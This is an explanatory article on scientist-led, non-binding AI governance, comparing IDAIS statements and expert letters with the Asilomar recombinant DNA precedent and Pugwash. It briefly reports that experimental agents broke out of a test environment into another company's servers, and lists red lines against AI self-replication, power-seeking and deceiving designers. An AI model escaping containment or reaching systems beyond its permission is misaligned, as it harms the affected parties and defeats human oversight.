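# Scientist-Led, Non-Binding Governance of AI: How Shared Principles and Safety Norms Are Agreed, Applied and Checked Across Countries

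## What scientist-led, non-binding governance means

In scientist-led, non-binding governance of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers propose and maintain the rules for their own field. They act as experts, not as delegates of their states, and breaking the rules carries no legal penalty. Someone who breaks them may still lose their reputation, a grant or a publication.

A recent example is the 2026 London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the fifth in a series that began in October 2023. The AI researchers there included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants drafted and signed a consensus statement over three days. They warned that within a year,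 non-state actors with minimal technical skill would have access to some cyberattack capabilities that states now hold. They asked states to commit to preventing this together and to put stronger safeguards on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The statement does not legally bind governments or the people who signed it.

### Three features that come apart

The London statement has the three features that define the model: researchers wrote it, it has no legal force, and it is meant for people in more than one country to act on. Who writes a document doesn't settle whether it is binding, because some of what scientists write is binding and some of what governments write is not.

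In radiation protection, scientists recommend exposure limits and legislatures turn them into law, which courts enforce. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of radiation scientists and physicians, recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year on top of natural background and medical exposure. The Commission cannot compel anyone to follow this limit, but the European Union wrote it into a 2013 directive that member states had to put into their own law, so it now binds operators there. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, count this route, in which several countries write one standard into their regulations, among the ways to make AI rules consistent across borders.

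Governments also issue non-binding texts. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which is voluntary for developers of advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the code among official efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, because many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

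Companies also make their own promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, as reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The government hosted the accord, but the companies made the commitments. All six companies are American and the accord is formally national, though people everywhere use their products. Reach across borders is therefore the hardest of the features to define, since a text can have authors from thirty countries and be followed in only one, or the reverse.

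Lawyers call non-binding texts soft law, meaning written standards of conduct that no court or regulator directly enforces. Faveri and colleagues contrast it with hard law, the statutes that legislatures pass and the regulations that executives adopt. They list companies, non-profits, standard-setting bodies and industry associations as the usual writers of soft law, with no separate entry for scientists acting on their own account. That seems about right, since scientists play a minor part in writing it. Faveri and the law professor Gary Marchant have catalogued more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related matters. Companies are already unsure which of the many texts to follow, so a new one from a group of scientists has to attract attention before anyone considers its merits.

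### Principles, norms and rules

The texts also differ in how specifically they tell people what to do. The usual terms come from political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which defines an international regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in an area of international relations. For Krasner, a principle is a belief about how the world works or what is right, a norm is a standard of behaviour defined in terms of rights and obligations, and a rule prescribes or forbids a specific action. In AI, "norm" is used slightly more narrowly. A safety norm is a shared expectation about a particular action that reduces risk, such as running a given test before releasing a model.

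Incident reporting illustrates the difference between a principle, a norm and a rule. In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the principle is that companies must not conceal serious safety problems. The norm is that they notify others, investigate and fix the problem promptly. The rule would require them to report critical incidents within about 72 hours, and would define these to include stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and failed biological safeguards. If an incident comes to light, outsiders can judge whether the company met the deadline more easily than whether it honoured the principle.

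GCSP overstates the role of voluntary action when it says that aviation, nuclear power and public health adopted such reporting deadlines without waiting for treaties. In European aviation, the 72-hour deadline comes from a 2014 regulation. The International Health Regulations, which bind states, give them 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once they have identified a possible international emergency.

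Most scientists' texts on AI are closer to principles than to rules. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the IDAIS participants proposed five red lines that nobody should ever allow an AI system to cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, and none should act to increase its own power unduly. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. These red lines are much more specific than "AI should be safe", but somebody has to define "unduly" and "substantially" before a laboratory can test for either.

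### What "prudent" and "flexible" require

The Beijing signatories asked for a "prudent" international regime, and supporters of soft law usually praise it as "flexible". In practice, both "prudent" and "flexible" have fairly definite meanings.

Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, argued at the 2024 Seoul AI summit that a prudent regime acts before anyone has proved harm. He said that because the technology's course is so uncertain and the stakes are so high, the precautionary principle should apply and countries urgently need to agree on which risks are intolerable.

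In practice, this moves the burden of proof to developers. The Beijing signatories want developers to show convincingly that a model will not cross a red line, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers over who should have to prove what. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty on dangerous AI, also want developers to produce evidence of safety. Righetti, another researcher, assumes instead that policymakers will have to prove danger, and wants tests that would persuade anybody, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

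Developers cannot use current tests to prove that their systems are safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If that is right, putting a strict burden of proof on developers amounts to banning whatever falls under it. A ban may be the correct policy for some capabilities, but it is a much larger request than the word "prudent" suggests.

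A flexible regime is revised as evidence arrives. The Beijing signatories called their list of red lines non-exhaustive and said they would build on it at later meetings. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asked experts and safety authorities to keep updating the list of verified safety practices as the science changed.

Many proposals identify risky models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. However, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If, for illustration, they cut it to a third each year, a model that needs $10^{25}$ FLOP today would need $10^{25}/3^2$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, in two years, well below the threshold if it stayed the same. Miotti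 and Wasil therefore propose that states review the threshold at least once a year, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions might be needed every couple of months.

Revising a norm can also mean loosening it. In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries signed an open letter on models that can carry out cyberattacks. They recommended that organisations begin by air gapping such models, which means cutting them off from the internet and every other outside network, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. An international body would then standardise safer ways of connecting them, and the strict default could be relaxed. The letter is prudent and flexible, although some harm had occurred before it was signed. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company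 that hosts AI models.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the case for starting with soft law rests on a problem that David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and users depend on it, so changing it has become slow and expensive.

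People who work on AI risk complain of both troubles at once. When Nobel laureates and other experts issued a declaration in Rome in July 2026, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz called AI "a technology we do not understand" (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Ten months earlier, more than 200 scientists and public figures had called for international red lines, warning that waiting could leave "less room, both technically and politically", for effective action (CoinGeek, *Over 200 leaders, experts demand global 'red lines' for AI use*).

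The argument for soft law is roughly that a legislature needs years to pass a statute, and an early statute will contain mistakes that nobody yet has the information to avoid and that are hard to remove later. A group of scientists can write a norm in days on thin evidence and replace it the next year. This makes early mistakes less harmful, and so lets people act during the only period when AI is easy to steer. Canada's experience supports the point about slowness. Its comprehensive AI bill was only partway through the legislative process when it died because Parliament was prorogued.

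Law is less rigid than its critics claim, because it can include a way to update its rules. The EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California bill that the governor vetoed all gave a public office the job of revising their compute thresholds. Law can also be undone quickly, as when President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025.

A more serious difficulty is that soft law helps when a technology's effects are still unknown, but does little to make companies comply. If companies ignore a voluntary norm while it is still easy to follow, the technology becomes entrenched anyway, and scientists then have only the same voluntary norm to rely on when change is much harder. Collingridge's dilemma is a good reason to begin with soft law, but not a reason to think it will be enough. The people who called for red lines in 2025 did not think it would be, and wanted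 governments to reach an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026.

### Epistemic communities

Scientists with no legal power have changed what states do, and the political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how. In his account, an epistemic community is a group of experts, usually spread across several countries, who agree on what causes a problem, what counts as good evidence about it, and which values and policy aims should guide a response. Members advise or work for ministries in different countries, and because each government hears the same diagnosis, their policies become more similar.

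Haas's best-known case is pollution in the Mediterranean. In the early 1970s many coastal governments saw the problem mainly as oil from ships, and some of the developing countries suspected that environmental controls would hold back their industry. The United Nations Environment Programme set up joint monitoring by marine laboratories around the sea and gave the poorer laboratories equipment and training. The scientists pressed for a wider view that included the sewage, farm run-off and factory waste that rivers and pipes carried from the land. The coastal states adopted an action plan in 1975, signed a convention in Barcelona in 1976, and added a protocol on pollution from land in 1980. In a 1989 article Haas argued that the plan had strengthened these experts inside their own governments, and that the countries where they gained access to decision-makers became its strongest supporters.

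The case supports voluntary governance less than it may seem to, because the experts obtained a treaty. Levy, Young and Zürn, in a survey of work on international regimes, treat this as typical, since nearly all environmental regimes include at least one formal agreement among states. Expertise is also only one possible explanation for the treaty. Krasner lists knowledge as one of five causes of regimes, along with self-interest, political power, general norms and principles, and custom. A country whose economy depends on its beaches, for example, has reasons to want clean water whatever its biologists think.

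It is doubtful that AI researchers form an epistemic community, but they do have channels to governments. For Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each named a representative to an advisory panel, while more than 100 independent experts kept full discretion over the content. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) suggests that such a body can do what diplomats cannot, because governments define AI safety according to their own politics (China's definition includes sovereignty and social stability), whereas scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty and being contradicted. The commentary also warns that some scientists bring their politics to work and that policymakers can co-opt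 or blame "independent" experts as it suits them.

AI researchers do not agree on causes. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio signed the October 2026 letter, but LeCun did not. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk from AI. Researchers also lack settled standards of proof, whereas the Mediterranean scientists could test water samples. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's test results, so two laboratories testing the same model in good faith may reach different conclusions.

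### The levers scientists hold

Without the force of law, scientists have to work with the powers that their profession already gives them.

- **Publication.** Editors and conference organisers decide what appears and can set conditions. The lever is real, but politics can move it. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of US sanctions, and several Chinese scientific bodies then stayed away, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. A company that keeps its research to itself does not feel this lever at all.
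- **Funding review.** Scientists sit on the panels that judge grant proposals and can turn down a project or ask for safeguards. Their say ends where private money begins. The Beijing signatories wanted developers and governments to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety, and could only ask.
- **Hiring.** Heads of laboratories choose whom they take on, and sought-after researchers choose whom they will work for.
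- **Reputation.** A public signature, or its absence, tells colleagues where someone stands. Ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2025 call for red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* records. The chief executives of those companies did not.
- **Advice to governments.** On the second day of the Beijing meeting the scientists took their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, who discussed them with some enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

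Scientists have no right to inspect AI models. Outsiders see only the models that companies let them see, and even a state body can lose access. Until October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. Scientists also cannot fine anyone or control what companies decide, and this lack of control may be the most important gap. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. If people inside the companies think they need a government's help for that, outside scientists are unlikely to achieve it by writing letters.

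Governing by these means follows a rough order. Somebody has to bring together scientists whose governments may be rivals. The scientists need to settle what the evidence shows before they draft shared principles or priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is a recent example. They then have to turn the principles into norms that a laboratory can test, and get researchers and companies to follow them. Sometimes they must also agree to pause research or withhold results, and somebody always has to check that the signatories keep their word. A legislature might do the job better at any of these steps, and several places already have AI statutes in force. Molecular biologists went through much of this sequence in the 1970s, around a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California.

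## The recombinant DNA precedent, step by step

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA with enzymes and splice a fragment into a carrier, often a plasmid, which is a small ring of bacterial DNA. They then put the carrier into a bacterium, which copies the foreign fragment each time it divides. The first reports of the technique appeared in 1972. By mid-1976, the scientists who used it had paused some of their own experiments and agreed on safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had also made a stricter version of those rules a condition of its grants.

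### A voluntary pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Pollack urged Berg to avoid bacteria that grow in the human gut, such as *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Berg later wrote that several scientists feared such bacteria might escape and give people cancer, so his group postponed the work.

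Other laboratories soon had the same tools. In the summer of 1973, scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to send an open letter to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, suggesting that the Academy set up a committee to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of one, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter of their own. As the National Institutes of Health (NIH)'s *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) records, they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards better. They also asked NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

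According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the moratorium covered only two types of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The committee advised caution about joining other animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask anyone to stop. Biologists could therefore comply without leaving the field, which probably made the moratorium easier to agree to.

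### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, puts attendance at 155, with 83 people from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Other accounts usually give about 140 or 150. The organisers invited researchers who were doing or considering this work and experts on its possible hazards. They did not seek official government representatives.

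Much of the drafting took place before the conference, when working groups on different kinds of experiment met and wrote papers with recommendations. At the end of the third day the organisers combined the results into a provisional statement. On the last day the participants debated it section by section, amended it and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions.

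The participants never discussed the draft's fifth section, so the organisers left it out of the final statement. They attached to their report a suggested outline for monitoring compliance. The scientists had agreed on rules but not on who would check that laboratories followed them.

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the final statement, had as its central principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and acknowledged that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It advised against some experiments altogether for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

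### Matching containment to hazard

The new NIH committee met the day after Asilomar ended and spent the rest of 1975 turning the conference's statement into detailed guidelines. Its July draft drew many critical letters, most complaining that it was too lax. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

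The guidelines combined two scales. The first, physical containment, ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one with open benches. A P2 laboratory limited access during experiments and required safety cabinets for work that threw a lot of droplets into the air. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards from the corridor and nobody handled open vessels outside a cabinet. A P4 laboratory was a sealed facility with air locks and showers, where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

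Biological containment meant using microbes that could barely live outside a laboratory. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot considers it a major advance to come out of Asilomar. EK1 systems combined *E. coli* K-12, a harmless strain already used in laboratories around the world, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA. For EK2, researchers weakened the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 required further tests to confirm that an EK2 system was as weak as it had seemed.

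*Appendix I*, in a later edition of the National Institutes of Health's rules, gives the test for EK2 systems that use a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry foreign DNA. Under laboratory conditions that imitate nature, no more than 1 in $10^8$ phage particles may perpetuate the foreign DNA. If a flask held $10^{11}$ particles, up to $10^{11}/10^8 = 1{,}000$ of them could still do so, so researchers also needed the cabinets and air locks.

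Suppose that a laboratory in 1976 wanted to find a gene in the liver of an adult monkey. The usual method was a "shotgun" experiment, in which researchers cut up all of the animal's DNA, put the fragments into bacteria and searched for the one they wanted. They did not know what the other fragments contained. Some might hold a dormant virus, and a virus that infects monkeys is more likely to infect humans than one from a frog. The guidelines therefore demanded more containment the closer the source was to humans:

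| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Adult primate tissue | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Primate embryos | P3 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants and simpler animals with no known toxin or pathogen | P2 with EK1 |

The monkey experiment fell into the top row. The laboratory could choose a more secure building or a weaker microbe, since either would reduce the chance of a harmful escape. At Asilomar, the scientists had asked for both a moderate-risk laboratory, roughly P3, and a weakened host.

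The laboratory could also work at a lower containment level if it chose safer material or learned more about it. Embryonic tissue, which is less likely to have picked up viruses, required only P3 with EK2. Once the laboratory had isolated a single fragment, characterised it rigorously and shown it to be free of harmful genes, it could continue at P2 with EK1, so researchers had a practical reason to collect evidence about safety.

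### Where the rules got their force

Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, was legally supposed to assess the environmental impact of the guidelines before issuing them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he explains that he decided not to wait, partly because by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary Asilomar agreement. The purely voluntary phase had lasted less than two years.

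NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding rather than relying on goodwill. Anyone who broke them would lose their NIH grant or contract. Other federal agencies then adopted the same rules for the research they paid for. The guidelines were still not law, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, but an agency could enforce them against anyone who took federal funds. This is an example of hardening, in which a voluntary norm becomes a condition of funding, a contract term or a law.

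The rules did not cover private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of them meant to extend the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. NIH later invited companies to comply voluntarily, and by 1983, according to Talbot, 51 had registered their safety committees. Companies also asked for approval before growing large cultures to make insulin and growth hormone. This is only modest evidence that industry will follow a scientists' norm by choice, because the count leaves out any companies that did not register, and those that did had seen Congress consider compulsory rules.

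### Britain and the rest of Europe

No American rule could bind a laboratory in Paris or Edinburgh, but the norm spread because foreign scientists had helped write the Asilomar statement and NIH promoted its guidelines abroad. NIH sent the guidelines to foreign embassies in Washington, and on the day of their release the head of its recombinant DNA office left for Geneva to brief the World Health Organization.

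Britain built its own system on a similar idea. A working party had reported to Parliament on these experiments in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. A second group produced the Williams Report in 1976, and the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to advise on proposed experiments. Fredrickson compares the British approach to common law, in which minimum rules develop through decisions on particular cases, whereas the Americans wrote an extensive code. With a code, laboratories know in advance what they must build, but someone has to rewrite it whenever the science changes.

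*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization compared the two models in detail and left other European countries to choose between them, while a committee of the European Science Foundation recommended the British one. Regulators did not need identical rules, since both systems relied on physical and biological barriers. British law also went further than US law by requiring laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work from 1978.

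### A city council steps in

Even in the United States, scientists and federal officials did not have final authority over recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker, a physician and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

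The lay reviewers in Cambridge heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The city council adopted their report the next month, which made guidelines drafted by scientists into local law almost unchanged. At least five other towns and two states also made the guidelines mandatory.

### Relaxing the rules

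The guidelines needed revising within six months, according to Fredrickson. He regretted that the molecular biologists had not brought in more experts on infection, who understood how unlikely it was that K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA would not turn it into a pathogen.

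NIH had promised to revise its guidelines frequently but had created no procedure for doing so. The revised version took effect only in January 1979, thirty months after the original, and in the meantime NIH had to deal with public hearings, objections from environmental groups and two lawsuits. The new guidelines lowered containment for most experiments and exempted some completely. They also let anyone propose a change, which the committee would consider at an open meeting after a public comment period. Once these guidelines were in place, NIH amended the rules about every three months.

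The experts who signed the October 2026 letter on AI cyberattacks also want to start with strict isolation and relax it later. The NIH experience suggests that their initial rules should include a procedure for relaxing them.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

Only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed experiments in 1975, so a small group of scientists could reach most of the researchers involved. AI is somewhat similar, since few companies have the computing power to train a frontier model. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

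The difference in funding is greater. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* cites Berg's point that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, which left them free to meet and speak openly. Most leading AI scientists work for private companies, which do not depend on public research grants, so NIH's sanction would barely affect them. The sanction did not apply to private companies in the 1970s either, but they were then a small part of the field.

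Biotechnology later lost this advantage. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a workshop on the 25th anniversary of Asilomar, which many of the original organisers attended. The participants concluded that the model no longer suited their field, partly because strong commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves. If so, the model is also a poor fit for AI in 2026, where commercial interests are already central.

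Most biologists also used the same bacterial strain, so a single set of rules covered most experiments, and researchers could measure how many weakened microbes survived. Nearly all frontier models are likewise large neural networks trained in similar ways, but AI researchers lack an equally dependable way to measure safety.

Laboratories could also contain the hazard by isolating experiments inside a building and using weakened microbes. The National Institutes of Health calculated that an altered strain that made up 90 per cent of a bacterial population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival would shrink to one part in a million in 207 generations, or little more than a week if each generation lasts an hour. A copied AI model does not weaken in this way. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. The 1976 guidelines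 prohibited any deliberate release into the environment, whereas AI companies make their money by releasing models to the public.

Finally, the scientists gave up little by waiting. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment, and no company yet had a product to lose. There were early signs of commercial interest, since Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California applied to patent their gene-splicing technique in 1974. By contrast, an AI company that pauses today gives up sales and may fall behind its rivals.

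Of these differences, funding probably matters most. The other conditions made it easy for scientists to comply, but the threat of losing grants gave NIH leverage over those who were tempted not to. Someone would need similar leverage over AI companies, perhaps through the chips they buy or the governments they sell to.

### Three readings of Asilomar

People still disagree about whether Asilomar should be copied. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and a lead organiser of a 50th-anniversary summit there in February 2025, opened the summit by describing three competing accounts of Asilomar (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

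In one account, Asilomar is a model of ethical self-government. The scientists did raise the alarm themselves, before anyone had come to harm and even though this held back some of their own work. By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones and nobody had demonstrated a hazard, so the safeguards may never have been tested against a real danger, and whether they would have contained one is unknown.

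Others think the exercise hurt science for no good reason. The thirty-month freeze supports their view, and Fredrickson thought the scientists' caution had set off a dangerous overreaction. He still believed that the scientists had been right to pause given what they knew, and that others facing similar uncertainty should do the same.

The harshest account is that an elite excluded the public and acted in its own interest to escape regulation. Berg recalled one scientist at the meeting warning that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and legislation, so escaping regulation was at least part of the motive. The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into force the following month and dealt with weapons separately. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation may protect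 scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust.

Non-scientists also gained a say in the rules. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before he issued them. The 1978 revision enlarged the NIH committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also gave the local community at least two seats on every institution's safety committee. Officials and city councillors brought about much of this openness, and Fredrickson remembered that many people had resented his decision to hold the hearing.

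## Bringing scientists from rival countries together

Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked in the United States or in countries friendly to it. A similar meeting on frontier AI would need both American and Chinese scientists. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

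Because the American and Chinese governments distrust each other, much of the contact happens through track-two dialogues, where private experts discuss relations between states unofficially. Concordia AI counts 12 of these between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs one with Tsinghua University. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies while both governments keep "total deniability". This deniability makes governments more willing to tolerate the talks, but it also lets them ignore the results more easily.

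### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences are a Cold War precedent for bringing scientists from rival countries together. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto urging scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The participants talked in private and spoke for themselves. The conferences have continued ever since.

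In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

Historians tend to make narrower claims. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argued that contact with American scientists helped Soviet scientists persuade their own leaders that missile defences would speed up the arms race. American scientists made the case against missile defences at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when he heard it from the US government in 1967, and the two countries did not sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty until 1972.

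In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to help enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests, with less need for foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December and offered to accept three detectors on Soviet soil. But the governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

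Pugwash's influence is still disputed, since both governments had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and radioactive fallout from tests had angered the public. Historians such as Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse have also been wary of histories written by Pugwash's own members.

People also questioned the scientists' independence. Soviet participants needed official permission to attend, and in 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. But the Soviet leadership was unlikely to listen to scientists it did not trust.

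### Choosing a host and a guest list

A private host can keep a dialogue going when relations between governments worsen. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019 with money from two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. It has held twelve rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president, writes Yaqi Li, an international relations graduate, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Li contrasts it with US–China cooperation on climate, which depended on political leaders and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew his support in his first term.

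However, a private host's reputation affects how people see the meeting. Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union in 1960, which made it awkward for Western scientists to accept his money, and Pugwash looked for other donors. Private dialogues can also have little connection to policymakers. In 2024, Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Li considers it more precise than anything the US government has produced, but found no mechanism for getting its definitions into American technical standards.

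A neutral government can issue visas, pay for the meeting and have its own officials attend. It also has to keep both sides content, which probably favours a mild agenda.

A standing association provides continuity and can attract many more people. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brought more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to Paris for its second annual conference, as Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports. A conference of that size is good for spreading ideas and recruiting people, but it is too large for participants to negotiate a text line by line.

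Organisers must also decide whom the participants speak for. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. The two delegations of former officials and experts talked off the record, then published joint recommendations in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Delegations make it clear which country has accepted a recommendation, but their members may feel obliged to defend their country's position.

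Scientists who attend in a personal capacity can change their minds more easily, and their employers can disown what they sign. How freely they can speak for themselves varies by country. Li notes that Chinese AI governance institutions are closer to the state than Western ones, so Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or an official one. This closeness also gives Chinese researchers more influence at home, much as it did for the Soviet scientists at Pugwash.

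In closed meetings, participants can admit ignorance or criticise their own government. Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The drawback is that outsiders see the final text without the objections that participants raised and dropped. Asilomar's organisers let reporters in, and the biologists still argued frankly, though none of them was negotiating across a political divide as wide as today's.

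Senior scientists can get meetings with political leaders that working engineers cannot. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and two former American technology executives met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of China's Politburo, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). A meeting can produce a warning without engineers, but it needs them to produce a safety norm because they know what a test costs and whether a laboratory could run it.

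### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

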